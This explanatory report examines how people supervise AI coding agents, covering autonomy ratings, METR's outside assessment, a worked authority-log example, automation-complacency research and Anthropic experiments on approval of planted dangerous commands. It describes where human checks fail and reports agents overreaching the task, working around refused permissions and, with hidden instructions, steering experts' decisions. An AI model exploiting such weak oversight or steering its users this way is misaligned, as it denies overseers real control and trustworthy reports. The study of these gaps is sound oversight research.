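To study agents beyond its own product, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions from the public interface. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions for complex goals, compared with 87% for the simplest. This may be because approving every step of a long job is impractical, and because experienced users bring more of the complex work.

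The involvement figures are probably too high, because when Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. But customers may also review the work later, outside the records that Anthropic can see. And because the sample consists of single actions, an agent that makes hundreds of small file edits counts for far more than one that makes a single bank transfer. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions across all customers therefore doesn't show that the risk is low for a company whose agent makes bank transfers.

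A company can avoid several of these problems by studying its own agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined activity records from Claude Code with data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It counted everything between one human input and the next as a turn, then grouped turns into sessions to study supervision. Pellworth could do the same and add information that Anthropic cannot see, such as which database a password gives access to.

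### Ratings of who leads the work

Logs are good for counting an agent's actions but poor evidence of who directed a task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes a large share of the code, but Claude could type most of the lines even if a programmer dictated every function. A rating measures how people and the agent divided the whole task.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced such a rating for the company's research and development. It was one of three measurements, and the others cover how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power. The rating uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL0 the AI takes no part. At the next levels it assists and then collaborates. At AL4 it leads,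 completing most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. At AL5 it works with no human involvement.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the measured AI research and development work inside Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work, and none of it reached AL5.

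To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude, the system under study, then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Two copies of the same model may misinterpret "leading" in the same way, or may give too much weight to work that leaves a written trace over work that may not, such as a conversation in which a researcher rejects three directions and picks a fourth.

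The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the AL4 threshold is set. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest change in how people worked could have moved a quarter of tasks into AL4. A change this large leaves little doubt about its direction, but its speed is less certain. Reporting the share of tasks at every level each month would help, because it would show a steady movement from AL2 to AL3 before any tasks reached AL4.

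Asking employees would not solve the problem of the rater. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier work by METR had also shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Marit could have two people at Pellworth, one of them from outside her team, rate the same twenty tasks separately and compare the results, as Cihon and colleagues did for code. Frequent disagreement would show that a rise of a few points means little, though agreement wouldn't prove the ratings right.

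#### An outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside study of the same company. The work took over eleven weeks, required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

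METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The assessment measures AI's effect on the pace of research, so it doesn't verify the 26%. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely speed up research if those tasks weren't what slowed it down, or it could double the pace while people still made every important choice. But the assessment makes it less likely that the index is high only because the rater was generous, since an outside group using different data also found that AI was contributing a great deal.

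A reported figure can also depend heavily on who reports it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

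Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the redactions as a sign that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public evidence suggests. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

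### An authority log

Pellworth can keep an authority log, a dated record of what the agent may do, what it does and who agreed to it. Suppose the agent took 1,000 actions a day in January and Marit approved them all. By December it takes 4,000 a day, and people approve 120 of them, mostly in daytime sessions where a developer still uses Manual mode. The share of actions that people approve has fallen from 100% to 3%.

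Suppose also that 1% of the actions are irreversible, close to the 0.8% that Anthropic found among its customers' agents. The number of irreversible actions that go ahead without a person's approval is then the number of actions, times the share without approval, times the share that are irreversible:

4,000 × 0.97 × 0.01 = 38.8

In December, about 39 irreversible actions a day went unapproved, compared with none in January. The agent was doing more work, and people were approving a smaller share of it. If the agent had still taken only 1,000 actions a day, with 3% approved, the number would have been about 10. If people had approved all 4,000 actions a day, it would have been zero.

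The calculation assumes that people approve irreversible actions no more often than other actions. If Pellworth required a person to approve every irreversible action, all 40 could be among the 120 approvals and none would go unapproved. The log therefore has to record whether someone approved each action beforehand and whether anyone could undo it. Marit's morning review happens too late to count as prior approval.

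Counting actions doesn't show how much each one affects. A Python program that deletes 10,000 patient records may appear in the log as a single command, while harmless edits to 50 files appear as 50 actions. Pellworth should separately list the few actions that reach live data or customers, with the number of records or people affected.

To find out whether the growth was autonomy creep, Marit compares these figures with the company's record of decisions. The table's numbers for the months in between are invented.

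| Month | Actions a day | Approved by a person | Irreversible and unapproved, at 1% | Decision on record since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Marit approves every command |
| June | 1,500 | 500 | 10 | None |
| September | 2,500 | 200 | 23 | The team adopts the automated reviewer |
| December | 4,000 | 120 | 39 | None |

The increases by June and December happened without a decision. The increase in September also counts as autonomy creep, even though the team discussed the automated reviewer and agreed to use it. In their August note, they wrote about daytime work and didn't mention the database password or the rule for Python, so they agreed to the reviewer without considering everything the agent could do afterwards.

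An increase should count as planned delegation only if the record meets the conditions for a deliberate decision described earlier and gives an expected range for the figures in the log. If the team had agreed in August to up to 25 unapproved irreversible actions a day, September's 23 would be within the plan and December's 39 would require a new decision. The record has to be written before the change, because people can easily find a good reason for an arrangement that already exists.

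The log counts every approval as a person's decision, but most of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. Counting them this way hardly changes the December total, because only about one of the 120 approved actions is likely to be irreversible. It matters much more in the early months, when Marit approved almost everything. If she had stopped reading the prompts in February, the log would still have shown zero irreversible actions taken on the agent's own authority, when the actual number was about 10 a day.

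## What happens to people who supervise reliable automation?

Marit stopped reading most of the prompts in May, after months of rarely having a reason to refuse one. Psychologists and engineers have long studied the same change in people who supervise aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. They say that when a reliable machine takes over the routine work, the supervisor's attention moves elsewhere and she loses track of what the machine is doing. In time, she may also lose some of the skill needed to correct it. The evidence about attention is much stronger than the evidence about skill.

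### The work that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. Takeovers tend to happen when the plant is in an unusual state, so they require more skill than ordinary running did, but the operators now get less practice.

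Bainbridge describes three things that operators lose when they only supervise: manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves, and a picture of what it is doing at the moment. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched for a year may perform like a beginner again, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. People also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves the less they use that knowledge. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a picture of the plant's current state, which someone who must take over at once doesn't have.

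This last problem is often milder in software. If Marit arrives in the morning to find a half-finished database change, she can usually stop everything and spend an hour working out what the agent did, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge makes the same distinction between processes that people can shut down with little loss and those they must keep stable while they think.

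Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. At Pellworth, the automated reviewer is the alarm, and nobody checks it. Requiring operators to do something doesn't guarantee attention either. Pressing "yes" takes even less thought than keeping the written log of readings that plants used to require, and Bainbridge points out that people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

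Her most serious objection is that the supervisor may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than a person, then asks a person to judge whether the computer is deciding well. That person can only check whether the results look acceptable. The objection is weaker for coding agents, because checking a fix is often easier than finding one. Marit can run a test that she could not have written quickly herself, but the problem remains for anything the tests don't cover.

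### Why attention moves elsewhere

Bainbridge argued mainly from experience in industry and offered few measurements. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people worse at noticing its failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the person was supposed to notice and correct it.

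For some participants, the system caught a constant share of faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system detected far fewer of the faults it missed than participants with the changing one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute period. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving the rest to the person. People whose system varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose system had constant reliability kept catching a low share. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes,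 the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up with the other group.

Among people with a constant system, whether the system was good or poor made no significant difference. This suggests that predictability dulled their attention more than quality did. But these subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the system was. This is consistent with the half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and even the more reliable system left a fault to catch every five minutes on average. The result shows that people neglected the gauges because other work competed for their attention. People who supervise coding agents usually have divided attention too, because they have their own work to do or, like some of the developers Park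 and colleagues watched, leave the agent running and do something else.

The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants who looked at the gauges less were partly following instructions, and this may have been sensible. The instructions don't explain the difference between the two groups, because both heard the same ones. But the word "complacency" implies that people checked less than they should have, and the experiment did not establish how much checking would have been right.

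At Pellworth, if Marit spent ten seconds on each of January's 1,000 commands a day, reading them would take nearly three hours, so it is reasonable for her to skip most of the test commands. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its risks warrant because it usually works. The term fits Marit only if she also skips the commands that reach the live database.

### How trust follows experience

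Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain that trust leads people to rely on a machine they can't fully understand. People base this trust on how the machine has performed, what they know of how it works, and what they believe its designers intended. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

A run of good performance is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose Marit reads 600 commands and finds none of them harmful. A standard approximation puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share at 3 divided by the number of cases:

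3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%

The true rate could therefore be as high as one in 200, which would mean 20 harmful actions a day at December's volume of 4,000 actions a day. It may be far lower, but 600 clean commands are too few to establish that.

Marit can also learn only from the failures she notices. As she reads less, she finds fewer mistakes, so the agent seems more reliable even if it has not changed, and her trust in it can keep rising.

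Lee and See add that how much people trust automation should depend on the situation. Marit has good reason to trust her agent to run tests, because it has run thousands without trouble, but that record is poor evidence that it can safely change a database. If she thinks of the agent simply as "reliable", she will extend her trust from common, harmless work to rare, dangerous work.

### Complacency and automation bias

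Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It differs from complacency, which is failing to look, because a biased supervisor may look carefully and still defer to the machine. Marit is complacent if she accepts a night's changes without opening them. She shows automation bias if she opens the fix for the duplicate reminders, reads the agent's explanation and accepts it without considering other causes.

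*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias, and treats them as overlapping because attention plays a central part in each. Both occur in experts as well as beginners. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The review found that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Telling Marit to be more careful is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

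A 1987 crash in Detroit illustrates the danger of relying on an alarm. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. They had relied on a warning system, which failed, instead of checking the setting themselves. All but one of the people on board died. Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart in a case like this, because the crew both skipped a check and took the alarm's silence to mean that all was well.

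The right remedy depends on why a supervisor misses problems. More time to review may help one who isn't looking, but it won't necessarily help one who reads the agent's account first and lets it shape how they interpret the evidence.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who look at every item miss a larger share of the bad ones when bad ones are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

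Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises two explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers who seldom find anything stop searching each picture sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

The effect can be much larger for some kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

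Given these numbers, a better agent might improve safety less than expected. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands contain a particular harmful mistake. Out of 1,000 commands, 20 are bad, and a reviewer who catches 92% of them misses 1.6 on average. A new model makes the mistake only 0.1% of the time, so 1 command in 1,000 is bad. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 27%, an average of 0.73 get through. The agent makes the mistake a twentieth as often, but the number of mistakes the reviewer misses falls only by about half.

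The catch rates come from a game with pictures, so the result is an illustration, not a forecast for code review. The new arrangement is still safer than the old one. But the reviewer used to stop about 18 bad commands per thousand and now stops about one per four thousand, so a company that still counts on her as a strong second defence is mistaken.

Some of these misses are hasty keypresses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people used to seeing no target sometimes press the "no target" key too quickly, then realise their mistake. When the experimenters let them correct their last answer, the miss rate fell sharply. A short delay between Marit's "yes" and the command might give her time to correct such a slip. The delay wouldn't help if she never recognised the command as harmful, and an "undo" button is useless if the command has already emailed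 every patient.

### Losing track of what the machine is doing

To take over from a machine, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what the system is doing, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects this awareness by giving people an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working out answers to merely following them. The effect depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

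Automation can also hide information that a supervisor needs. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the trouble. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

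A coding agent can do something similar. If the messaging service starts to reject a few of Pellworth's requests, the agent may add a rule to resend failed requests. The tests pass, and the reminders go out. Marit doesn't hear about the rejections until there are so many that resending no longer works.

Designers might avoid this by automating only part of the job. Kaber and Endsley tested that idea with 30 students and the ten levels of automation that later appeared in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. The students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and needed a strategy because there were too many to eliminate them all. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the experimenters switched off the automation three times, for a minute each, to simulate failures. In the other two, they froze the simulation three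 times and asked the students about the boxes to measure situation awareness.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer only helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer both generated options, perhaps because comparing two sets of ideas overloaded them. But the later paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reports that automating the physical work made it harder for people to recover after a failure.

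*From Here to Autonomy*, a 2017 review, holds that the more autonomy engineers add to a system and the more reliable it becomes, the less its operators know about what it is doing and the less likely they are to take over successfully. It calls this problem an automation conundrum.

### Does more automation always make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in 18 experiments. They ranked the arrangements in each by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. More automation improved performance while the machine worked, but when the machine failed, people with more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to helping choose an action.

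By that standard, Marit's agent crossed the line in January, before anyone loosened its permissions, because it was already choosing which commands to propose, even though she approved each one. An agent that only explained why a test had failed and left the fix to her would have stayed on the safer side.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute whether these results apply to skilled people doing complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. They combined those four with one of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. The table gives some of their results as correlations with the degree of automation. A 1 means a measure rose at every step, −1 that it fell at every step, and 0 that there was no consistent change. A dash means they list no result.

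| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own specialty | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

Automation clearly improved routine performance only for the airline pilots. No group lost situation awareness, and automation had a large positive effect on the nuclear operators' awareness, possibly because automated procedures freed them to follow the state of the plant.

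The table is good evidence against treating the trade-off as a general law. It is much weaker evidence that professionals cope well with failures, because it includes results from after a failure only for the air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the ranking method used by Onnasch and colleagues, although they used it in their own experiment. A zero in the table means the researchers found no significant trend, which can happen in a small study even when an effect exists.

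Jamieson and Skraaning first made this argument in reply to David Kaber's defence of levels of automation. They say he agrees that researchers should study real working conditions, and that models of how individuals process information may not describe operators of complex systems. Kaber hopes finer levels will improve the predictions, but they think the basic concept is faulty, so more data won't fix it. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber's version of level 3 driving automation calls for more human interaction than the industry standard does.

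Marit knows the software well and her task is complex, which makes her similar to the nuclear operators, but her working conditions are more like the students'. The operators work in crews, and supervising the plant is their whole job, while Marit supervises the agent between meetings and other work. The experiments on competing tasks suggest that this difference could matter more than her skill.

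### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which later operators would never acquire. She knew of one plant where managers had to be there at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value their skill, partly because it assures them that they could take over.

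*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew tended to keep these thinking skills better. The study tested the pilots only once, so it could not measure how much skill each had lost.

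If programming is like flying, Marit may still be able to write a correct function after a year of supervision but take longer to trace a fault through several systems, which is the skill she most needs when the agent goes wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, though. An engineer hired at Pellworth in September may face Bainbridge's other problem of never having learned to trace such faults at all.

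More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

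A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but this observational study can't establish that using AI caused it. The study compared different patients at different times and had no group of doctors who never used the AI. A change in the patients or the workload could have contributed. Even if AI was the cause, doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days when nothing highlighted the growths for them. Testing the same doctors repeatedly, with some randomly assigned to work without AI for several months, would separate these explanations.

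### What carries over to AI agents

The findings on competing tasks and rare errors should carry over best to AI agents, because they depend mainly on the person, not on how the machine works. Someone supervising a coding agent sees long stretches of acceptable work with occasional serious errors, and has time to do something else. Anthropic's experiment, in which most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, fits this expectation.

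The exact numbers from the flight simulation will not carry over to AI agents. A fault in the simulation was a pointer that had moved off the centre of its gauge, and everyone knew what to look for. An agent can do almost anything its tools allow, and a bad action may look like a good one. A command that deletes a table of appointments is correct if the table holds test data and disastrous if it holds real bookings. The supervisor has to know what the agent was trying to do and what the command would affect, so she will probably catch a smaller share of errors than someone watching gauges. Unlike a pilot, though, she can often pause the agent and read a full record of its work.

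Unlike gauges, agents also explain themselves in fluent language. A good explanation could restore some of the situation awareness that Marit lost while she was doing other things. Bainbridge thought that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow. An agent's explanation may seem to meet that requirement when it doesn't. If the agent misread the logs, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake clearly and confidently. Explanations may therefore reduce complacency by making the work easier to look at, but increase automation bias.

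Finally, suppliers replace the models inside agents, often several times a year. People in the flight experiments stayed more alert when reliability changed every ten minutes, but new models seem unlikely to have the same effect when months pass between changes and the new model looks much like the old one. A new model may also make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, which Marit has not learned to look for. The 600 harmless commands she read in the spring are weak evidence about a model that arrives in the autumn, and if she no longer reads the commands, she won't gather any new evidence.

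## Do people who approve an AI agent's work really check it?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments on people who approve an AI agent's work. The August experiment tested whether the approvers notice a harmful action. The October experiment tested whether experts adopt the agent's judgement as their own, even when a coin flip decided it.

### One dangerous command per tester

For the August experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command was a planted error, a known bad action inserted among real ones to test whether the supervisor notices.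 Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two blocked a command. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
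|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers stopped six of them. Letting either one block a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed than of those it caught, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

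Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more permission requests. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Each tester received only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report choosing at random when the command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who never read them.

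For the same reason, the experiment can't show who was checking. One tester in seven may have read every prompt, or every tester may have read about one prompt in seven. If a few people read everything, a company could give them the risky approvals, but that wouldn't work if everyone reads only now and then.

Marit could be more or less likely than the testers to catch a bad command at Pellworth. Marit has more reason to look, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Some may also have assumed that a test environment was safe. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a bad command at Pellworth might look like ordinary maintenance. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what Marit would catch, but it is good evidence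 that a company can't treat an approval as proof that someone read the command.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Small recording errors couldn't explain the gap of 800 to 6, but the choice of commands could have favoured auto mode, which Anthropic built to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. And because the comparison covered only dangerous commands, a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how much harmless work auto mode would block by mistake.

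The software developer Simon Willison wrote the day after the announcement that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

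### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate can't show whether they check the requests, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and they may well do so.

Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten harmful commands. Marit refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless commands because she would rather do those jobs differently. A colleague with the same prompts approves the ten harmful commands and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, even though only Marit stopped the harmful commands.

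The approval rate is easier to interpret alongside the August experiment, in which the right answer was known. Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so people do seem to treat dangerous commands somewhat differently. After 50 prompts, though, testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, which is not much higher than the 3% for ordinary users. The comparison is loose because the testers and users are different people doing different work.

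An approval rate also leaves out every command that no longer produces a prompt. If Marit refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts, her approval rate is 97%. Suppose 800 of those prompts were for test commands, none of which she refused, and she then allows these commands permanently. The same work now produces 200 prompts and she still refuses 30, so her approval rate falls to 85%, although she reads no more carefully than before.

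Repeated approval also doesn't show that people have come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. One interviewee said that after they refused the agent permission several times, it carried on with another approach, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The August experiment counted every refused command as caught, but in a real session the agent might cause the same harm in another way.

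### Why do people push back on plans?

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan describes the agent's proposed work, usually in ordinary language, and users are better placed to judge that than a request for a single permission.

Suppose the agent plans to move the appointment reminders to the new messaging service and then delete the old reminders table. It shows Marit the plan once, before she turns to other work, and she objects because she knows the billing team still uses that table. If the agent instead asked her to approve the deletion that afternoon, as one line of database code, she would first have to work out what the code did. By then, she would also have answered dozens of other prompts.

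Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some products only ask whether to allow "this action". Products tend to use more informative displays for other decisions, such as file edits, where the person approving can preview the changes.

Reading a raw command carefully may not help much. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in an analysis of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information, with some reports in both groups. The counts show that some approvals fail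 for reasons other than inattention, but not how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

People who approve commands one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers such cases. For example, an agent might copy patient records into a folder and later share that folder with a contractor. Marit could reasonably approve both requests if she had forgotten the first by the time she saw the second.

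This evidence makes it plausible that people check plans better than commands, but the 39% is weak evidence that they catch more harm. A user may reject a plan because she wants a smaller change or prefers a different tool. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because no work has begun. And nobody knows what share of the plans deserved rejection. Anthropic could test whether people catch harm in plans by planting a dangerous step in some of them, as it did with commands, and counting how many people object. But even someone who checks a plan well hasn't checked actions that the plan doesn't mention.

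Another experiment gives reason to doubt that making fewer, broader decisions always improves checking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for whole categories of consequences, deciding for each category whether the agent could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. The study compared this arrangement with two others, including a standard one with a human in the loop, and counted cases of overreach, in which the agent did something the task did not require.

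People who had written rules saw fewer prompts about overreach, but they approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less overreach than people in the standard arrangement. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules, they had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Rule-writers also saw a different mix of prompts from the other groups, because they received prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". That difference doesn't fully explain the result, since rule-writers had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions the researchers could compare across the arrangements. Fewer prompts may reduce fatigue without necessarily making people more sceptical.

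### When a coin flip sets the agent's opinion

The right answer in the August experiment was to refuse, but much of an expert's work has no single right answer because the evidence supports more than one choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines whether experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that summary, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused an effect. They worked with Claude Code and had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end the service. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%.

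Each analyst had to make four decisions to reach an estimate, each between two defensible options. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or conceal results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against that option.

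An agent with no influence would have matched the analysts' choices about half the time. They went with its preference in 86% of decisions. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the figure for each:

| Decision | The two options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | The same for every farm, or more for larger producers | 90% |
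| Method of comparison | Changes after farms enrolled, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

When the agent preferred the second option instead of the first, the share of analysts choosing the first was 72 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Because the agent's preference was chosen at random, the merits of the options can't explain the difference.

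KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so many analysts probably had no view of their own to defend.

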